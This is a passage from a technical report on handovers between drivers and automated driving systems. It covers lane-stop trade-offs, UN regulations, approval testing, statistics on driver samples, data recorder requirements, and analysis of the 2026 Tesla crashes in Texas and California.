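On the other hand, the system may be wrong to stop. For the driver in thick gloves, blocking the driver's inputs would turn a sensor error into a forced stop. The driver may also see smoke, or a truck approaching fast from behind, that the system has not detected. And a fault serious enough to require a stop may also impair the system's ability to identify dangerous inputs.

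Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose 1,000 drivers try to steer out of the lane during the stop, and 200 of them have a vehicle alongside. If the system does not intervene, 30 of those 200 hit that vehicle. Of the cars that stay in the lane, 1% are hit from behind. Suppose also, for simplicity, that drivers who leave the lane successfully face no further risk.

| What the system does | Hit a vehicle alongside | Hit from behind | Total |
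| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allows every intervention | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Blocks every intervention | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocks steering only into an occupied lane | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the stopping place is more dangerous and 5% of the cars that stay are hit from behind, blocking everyone causes 50 collisions and becomes worse than allowing everyone. Blocking only into an occupied lane causes 10, still the fewest of the three. It also tolerates some sensor errors, since its total in the original example rises only from 2 to about 5 if the sensors miss one in ten of the vehicles alongside.

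The model leaves out false detections, which would block some drivers' input because of a vehicle that isn't there. It also counts a side scrape as equal to being hit by a truck, though the truck collision is usually much worse. Even so, conditional blocking looks like the best default for a Level 3 car. It should apply only to the dangerous part of the input, so the driver could still brake harder, and it should end as soon as the lane is clear. A Level 4 car could use the full lock that Johansson and colleagues analysed.

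A separate remedy is needed for a driver who grips the wheel and seems attentive but has just woken up. Requiring the driver to look at both the road and a mirror, as in heavy traffic, would give them a moment to see the traffic before the car stopped braking.

#### The Transition Protocol

Karakaya combines the results of the four studies in what the thesis calls a Transition Protocol, a design for the transition phase of a car that can perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. It is meant for practical use, and Karakaya wants manufacturers to consider the findings alongside the technical requirements. One way to apply those findings to the commuter's car would be:

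1. Before braking, the system announces that it is going to stop and where, so that a driver who wants something else has time to take over properly.
2. It checks the neighbouring lanes continuously, because it needs this information both for its own lane change and for judging the driver's.
3. If the driver steers towards an empty lane, the system lets them take over. If the lane is occupied, it resists, shows where the other vehicle is and stops resisting when a gap opens.
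4. It brakes as gently as the road ahead allows, to give the drivers behind more time.
5. At standstill, it tells the driver that the system is off and that they will have to drive away manually.

When the vehicle announces that it will stop, a driver who doesn't want to stop may hastily grab the wheel to prevent it, before looking at the road. The message should therefore describe the traffic as well as the plan, for instance "Stopping in this lane. Car on your left."

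### What the new UN rules require

The general UN rules on automated driving exist in two versions under separate treaties. Draft Regulation 185 is the version under the 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not in force as of early December 2026 because the UN's objection period has not ended. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the proposal, expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted, all in favour. Thirteen would have to object to block it, which seems unlikely.

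The other version is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the parties established it on 24 June 2026 by consensus, with three abstentions. It does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country has to work it into its own rules, and a country that decides it can't must give notice of the reason. Neither version covers driver assistance, so neither applies to cars like the two Teslas.

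The rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over when asked, from features that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT, if the fallback user fails to respond, the system must automatically bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition". This term replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in at least one annex. It is more accurate, because stopping in a motorway lane reduces the risk but doesn't minimise it.

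The drafters have argued about what standard the stop must meet. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the document that explains the rules, objected to a passage which suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. SAE's revised wording requires features with and without a fallback user to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules once the car has left the conditions it can handle. This sounds stricter than Regulation 157, which lists the car's own lane as a possible stopping area without further comment.

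How much stricter this is depends on what counts as safe. According to the rationale for another SAE proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping location. It requires manufacturers to report a system that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it should, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. The working group also dropped an explanation of how the fallback might differ between the two kinds of feature, because it had not fully explored the differences.

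In its safety case, the manufacturer will have to argue that its choice of stopping place is safe, and an authority will have to decide whether it agrees. A record of every stop would be better evidence for this than a record of failures alone, which may omit a car that stopped in the fast lane at night and happened not to be hit. The record should include the reason for each stop, the lane, how hard the car braked and how long it stood there.

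## Testing a handover and reconstructing one that failed

A manufacturer can collect a record of real stops only once the car is on sale. Before that, an assessor has to provoke stuck handovers, first on a closed track and then in ordinary traffic. Testing will still miss some rare failures, and when one happens, an investigator has to work out from the car's data whether the person or the automated system was driving.

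### What the approval tests cover

Most of the track tests in the United Nations rules for Level 3 lane keeping concern driving, such as braking for a pedestrian or following a swerving car. A separate checklist covers handovers. The manufacturer demonstrates each item in its safety assessment, and the approval authority verifies it during the track and road tests. The table lists the main items and the failures they would expose.

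| Check | Would expose | Could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system issues a transition demand and escalates it | A chime or vibration that never starts | A driver who hears the warning and misunderstands it |
| Nobody responds, and the minimum risk manoeuvre begins | A system that waits for ever, or lets go of the steering with nobody driving | A driver who wakes up halfway through the stop |
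| The driver takes hold of the wheel after the demand | Software that ignores an ordinary grip | A grip in thick gloves |
| The driver overrides the system with the wheel or pedals | A system that keeps resisting a firm input | A steady push just below the threshold |
| The driver leaves the seat or unfastens the belt | A system that drives on with nobody available | A driver who fell asleep a few seconds ago |

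The assessor may also introduce faults, for example by disconnecting the chime or the grip sensor, to see what the protocol does when a message is lost, which a test of a car without faults cannot show.

The checklist mistakenly has the hazard lights coming on when the car reaches standstill, which could confuse an assessor. They should come on when the manoeuvre begins. Otherwise, following drivers would see no hazard lights during the nine seconds of braking from 130 km/h.

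The checklist doesn't require drivers who are new to the car or specify a number of repetitions. A professional who knows when the chime will sound can perform every item. This is a reasonable way to test the machine's half of the protocol, but it provides little evidence about the driver's half.

The authority may add tests of its own, and four would be useful for stuck handovers:

- Push the wheel at two-thirds of the override threshold for 30 seconds and see whether anything ends the stalemate.
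- Repeat the takeover in thick gloves, and again in sunglasses.
- Take over, let go of the wheel as soon as the system switches off, and see how the car signals that nobody is steering.
- Take over just before, exactly at and just after the moment when the minimum risk manoeuvre is due.

The last test checks for a race between the driver's takeover and the automated stop. If one computer registers the takeover while another starts the stop, the driver may be steering a car that is still braking. One second of braking at 4 m/s² slows the car by about 14 km/h.

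#### Tests on public roads

On public roads, the tester must override the system with the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake, and confirm that it does not switch on in a city or on an unsuitable stretch of motorway. Testing at the end of a motorway, at roadworks and at toll stations is only recommended, although these places are the most likely to trigger a transition demand. If the tester encounters none of them within 16 hours of testing, the manufacturer can supply results from its own tests.

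The testing normally lasts at least five hours in heavy congestion, plus ten hours in free-flowing traffic if the system can drive in it. The rules require testers to record 13 kinds of data, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to other vehicles. They don't require the system's mode, the force on the steering wheel, or the driver's grip or gaze. The authority can require further data, and for handovers it should ask for all four. Without them, testers can't use the data to distinguish a car steered well by either the driver or the system from one that both are steering.

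### Timing both sides of the handover

ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) is a technical report that defines what researchers can measure in a handover. It contains no binding requirements. For a handover to the system, it defines the time to release the controls as the interval from when the automation activates to when the driver has fully let go.

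The time to release the controls can be negative. Suppose the commuter presses the button, lets go after 0.5 seconds, and the system activates after 1.2 seconds. The time is then −0.7 seconds, and at 60 km/h the car covers 12 metres in that gap with nobody steering. If the system does not activate, as happened at 70 km/h, there is no time to record. A spreadsheet that skips empty cells would leave out these failed handovers, so testers should count them separately.

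For a handover back to the driver, ISO treats the time of the takeover demand as essential because it marks the start of the driver's transition. Useful later markers include when the driver stops the other task, first looks at the road, and puts hands and feet on the controls. The driver then requests manual control through an action the ISO report calls a significant driver intervention. The system's status may change immediately or after a delay.

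Most experiments stop timing when the driver intervenes, so they don't measure this delay. The driver in thick gloves might start steering three seconds after the demand, which looks like a quick takeover, even though the software never leaves automated mode. An assessor should therefore also record the time from the driver's intervention to the system switching off, and set a maximum for it.

Some Level 2 systems start steering again by themselves when the driver stops moving the wheel. To test whether this confuses drivers, researchers could ask them to steer around an object, relax their grip and then say who is steering. Instruments alone cannot show what the driver believes. ISO's report notes that it is easy to observe when the driver physically releases the controls, but less obvious when they have finished checking that the automation has taken over.

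In a silent failure, the system neither detects nor signals the problem, so there is no takeover demand to time from. The tester can instead cover the lane markings, for example, and start timing when the car begins to drift.

### Six cases from the European Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) gives developers of Level 3 and Level 4 cars 155 main questions to work through. The code came out of L3Pilot, a European project whose 34 partners included 13 carmakers. "No" can be an acceptable answer if the developer documents the reason, so the code isn't a pass-or-fail test.

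Several of the code's questions are about whether the developer has clearly defined when the minimum risk manoeuvre starts and ends, and whether the sensors can still supply the information it needs. The manoeuvre begins when the system is at its limits, so some of its usual information may be missing. Other questions are about whether test cases cover every condition that can start the manoeuvre and how other road users might react.

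Cao and colleagues point out that the right response depends on whether the system issued a demand, whether the driver noticed it and whether the driver reacted. An assessor can turn these three conditions into six cases.

| Demand | The driver reacts | The driver does not react |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not issued | The driver takes the wheel unasked. Does the system let go? | The system reaches a limit without asking. Does it stop by itself? |
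| Issued and noticed | The driver takes over normally. Does the handover finish? | The driver wants to see the end of the scene. Does the fallback start on time? |
| Issued but not noticed | The driver knocks the wheel by chance. Does the system take this for acceptance? | The driver sleeps through the warning. Does the fallback start? |

A tester could easily overlook the case where a driver knocks a control by accident. If the system accepts this as a takeover, the log will show a quick, successful takeover by someone who doesn't know they are driving.

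### How many drivers a test needs

Controllability, one of the three ratings in hazard analysis, is one of the code's 22 topics. For many of these topics, Cao and colleagues start from an older code for driver assistance, which Knapp and colleagues published in 2009. The older code contains a widely used test in which 20 drivers face the situation and all 20 have to cope with it.

If the true success rate is p, the probability that n drivers all succeed is pⁿ, assuming that their results are independent. To find the lowest rate that a perfect result supports at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

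p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 drivers, p is 0.861, so the test supports a success rate of at least 85%. The table shows how quickly the numbers grow.

| Drivers, all successful | Success rate supported | Failures this still allows in 100,000 handovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 86% | 14,000 |
| 29 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 299 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 29,956 | 99.99% | 10 |

ISO 26262 sets its controllability thresholds at 90% and 99%, so strictly speaking, 20 drivers are too few to support even 90%. If one of the 20 fails, the supported rate falls to 78%. A test meant to support 99% needs 299 drivers if none fail, and 473 if one does.

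A bad handover design can easily pass a test with 20 drivers. If it leaves one driver in 20 stuck, all 20 will still succeed 36% of the time. If it leaves one driver in 1,000 stuck, all 20 will succeed 98% of the time.

Repeated tests of the same people provide less evidence than the same number of tests of different people. Suppose 20 drivers each take over 15 times, giving 300 successes. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.5, a standard correction divides the 300 by 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, which leaves the equivalent of about 37 independent results. These support a success rate of only 92%. People also learn from repeating the test. In the Gothenburg study, confusion after Level 3 occurred only at the first takeover request, so the first attempt matters most.

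#### Finding rare failures on purpose

Deliberately testing unusual conditions can be a cheaper way to find a rare failure than recruiting 3,000 drivers. Suppose 2% of drivers wear thick gloves, and the handover gets stuck for all of them. A test with 20 randomly chosen drivers has a 67% chance of including no glove wearers and missing the problem, whereas one tester wearing thick gloves would find it on the first attempt.

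The assessor should therefore use the fault analysis to choose the tests. The tester can introduce known causes of failure directly, such as sunglasses or a lost message, and reserve random samples of ordinary drivers for finding causes that nobody thought of. TNO's drives in a BMW took a somewhat similar approach.

Machines can also do some of the repetition. A robot arm that performs one takeover every 20 seconds completes 2,995 in less than 17 hours. This is a good way to find timing faults in the software if the robot varies its grip, force and timing. If it repeats one perfect movement, 2,995 successes show only that this movement works.

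With a fallback, the driver doesn't have to respond as reliably. If 1% of drivers fail to respond and the fallback has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the probability that both fail is one in a million. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures have separate causes. A faulty grip sensor could both prevent a takeover and start an unnecessary stop, so the assessor has to check for shared parts before multiplying.

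### What the car has to record

To establish who had control, an investigator needs every change of mode, every transition demand, every override and the cause of each, all with times. For Level 3 lane keeping systems, the United Nations rules specify what the car's recorder, called the data storage system for automated driving, must log:

- when the driver switches the system on
- when the system switches off because the driver used the off switch, steered, or pressed a pedal while holding the wheel
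- transition demands, with one of eight causes, such as a planned event, an unavailable driver or a press on the brake
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, and the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- severe failures, detected collisions and triggers of the event data recorder, which stores data about a crash.

Each entry needs the date, the time to the second and the software version. The time may be wrong by up to one second. If several events share a time, the recorder must preserve their order. A one-second error matters more when an investigator compares the log with another source, such as a dashcam, because a car doing 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time.

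The data must survive a crash of the severity used in standard impact tests and remain readable without the car's main power supply. The recorder also needs protection against tampering. After a crash, investigators must be able to read at least the last 30 seconds of entries, together with the data from the event data recorder. If there are no entries from those 30 seconds, they must at least be able to read when the system last switched on or off during that trip. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The UN working party has considered a capacity of 2,500 entries, which it estimates would cover about six months of use.

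#### A log that points to the wrong driver

The required log can be accurate and still mislead. If a driver in thick gloves signals for the exit and steers up the slip road while the system stays active, the log can correctly show an active system even though the driver is steering.

| Time | What happens | Required entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:04:10 | The driver signals | Transition demand, because of the indicator |
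| 18:04:12 | The driver steers firmly, and the car follows | None |
| 18:04:20 | The system begins to brake | Minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 18:04:23 | The driver presses the off switch | System off, because of the switch |

Someone reading only the last column would conclude that the driver signalled and then did nothing for ten seconds. The recorder has no entry for the steering because the rules require it to log an override only if the override switches the system off or starts a transition demand.

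The log also leaves out refused requests. When the commuter pressed the button at 70 km/h, the system stayed off, so the recorder stored nothing. The press would have been the best evidence that the commuter believed the system was driving. A designer who wants to reconstruct mode confusion should record refused presses, the status shown on the display, the sounds the car played, and whether it detected hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Storing the steering force for the last 30 seconds would also reveal a stalemate.

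#### Which crashes American manufacturers must report

In the United States, a standing general order from NHTSA sets out which crashes a company must report. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a manufacturer must report a crash if driver assistance or an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the outcome was serious. Serious outcomes include a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash. NHTSA has amended the order several times, so the current text may differ.

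Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the system gave up control one second before impact. But a crash inside the window may have happened under manual, automated or shared control, and the report's entry for whether the system was engaged cannot show which. Investigators need the sequence of events to determine that.

### The Texas crash of June 2026

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a crash in Katy, Texas. At about 8.03 pm on 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. The street ends at a junction where through traffic has to turn right, but the car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). A person inside the house died, and the driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries. The road was dry and it was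 still light.

The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system. Data from the car indicate that before the crash he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

The driver, however, told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out while using it. Investigators found searches on his phone, including "Tesla FSD too timid". He faces a manslaughter charge.

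#### What the pedal data can establish

The data are strong evidence of who controlled the speed. If the car began at the speed limit and gained 5 m/s every second, it would have needed about 3.6 seconds and 80 metres to reach 70 mph. Both assumptions are only illustrative, but the result suggests that the driver pressed the accelerator for a few seconds, longer than an accidental tap.

It is less clear whether the driver or the system was steering. A driver can override the speed while the system still steers. The NTSB says the driver had the system engaged at the time of the crash and had overridden it with the pedal, but its preliminary findings don't establish whether the system was still steering. Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had said the system wasn't engaged, but the post it quotes says only that the driver "manually overrode self-driving".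 "Overridden" and "not engaged" are different states, and investigators need to know which applied to explain why the car didn't turn right.

The pedal data also cannot show what the driver intended or believed. A reading of 100% could come from a driver who wanted to go faster, mistook the accelerator for the brake, or had lost consciousness with a foot on the pedal. Elluswamy added that the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal stayed down after the impact, which is consistent with all three explanations. The phone searches suggest that the driver had found the system too cautious, but they don't show what he was doing that evening. Cabin footage, medical evidence and the pedal's position earlier in the trip would help distinguish between these explanations.

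The driver's statement that the software was on may have been partly true. He had engaged it, and a driver who doesn't know that pressing the accelerator overrides the software could think it was still driving. This would be mode confusion, but it would not make a Level 2 system responsible.

The Next Web goes further than the NTSB in concluding that the finding clears Tesla's software in this crash. The NTSB is still investigating all aspects of the crash and has not determined its probable cause. The victim's family is suing Tesla, claiming in part that the technology should have detected the end of the road and stopped. The pedal data make it hard to blame the system for the speed, but they leave open whether it should have rejected such an input on a residential street.

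### The California crash of October 2026

In Texas, the driver's foot overrode the system's control of the speed, but in California the driver may have done nothing. At about 11.45 pm on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, where officers were dealing with an earlier crash. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes dashcam footage of the car speeding past flares and cones and into the back of a parked patrol car. Two officers inside were seriously injured, and two others ran out of the way. The 22-year-old driver, who had not been drinking, told the California Highway Patrol (CHP) that he had been asleep while using Full Self-Driving.

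It is uncertain whether the system was on. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* compares the local reports. CBS Sacramento first reported that the CHP hadn't determined the system's status. Two days later, it reported that investigators described the car as being in Full Self-Driving mode. NBC Bay Area reported that the status was still unknown.

A CHP spokesperson said evidence suggested the car braked one to two seconds before the impact. The driver might have woken up and braked, or the car might have braked automatically. If the car was doing 105 km/h and braked at 8 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, it would still have hit the patrol car at about 62 km/h. A log of what triggered the braking would show whether the driver was awake by then.

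The driver's account is more believable than most because he admits to falling asleep at Level 2, which breaks the driver's basic duty. He can report that he switched the system on before he fell asleep, but only the car's data can show whether it was still on while he slept.

### What these crashes can show about Level 3

Neither crash involved a Level 3 handover. Both drivers were responsible for driving throughout, and neither system was required to issue a transition demand and wait ten seconds for a response. The crashes therefore cannot show how often such demands fail, whether a stronger warning would have woken the driver in California, or how well a minimum risk manoeuvre works. They also cannot give a Level 2 failure rate, because investigators study crashes and don't count trips that ended safely.

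A Level 3 designer can test two cases. In one, the driver presses a pedal to the floor without meaning to take over. In the other, the driver falls asleep just before the road closes. The right response in each case differs from what a Level 2 car has to do.

Under Regulation 157, the effect of a firm press on the accelerator depends on whether the driver is holding the wheel and whether the press would create an imminent risk of collision. The test plan should therefore include the Texas case with hands on the wheel, with hands off it, and with an obstacle ahead.

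If the driver is asleep, a Level 3 system would have to detect the flares and cones at the lane closure, issue a transition demand, and slow down or stop in time without assuming that the driver will take over. An assessor can test this on a track with a driver who doesn't respond.

The log would also give investigators better evidence to start from than they had in either case, although it wouldn't show what either driver believed. For the Texas crash, it would show whether the accelerator switched the system off or only started a transition demand. For the California crash, it would show whether the system was on, whether it had issued a demand because the driver was unavailable, and whether an emergency manoeuvre began before the impact.
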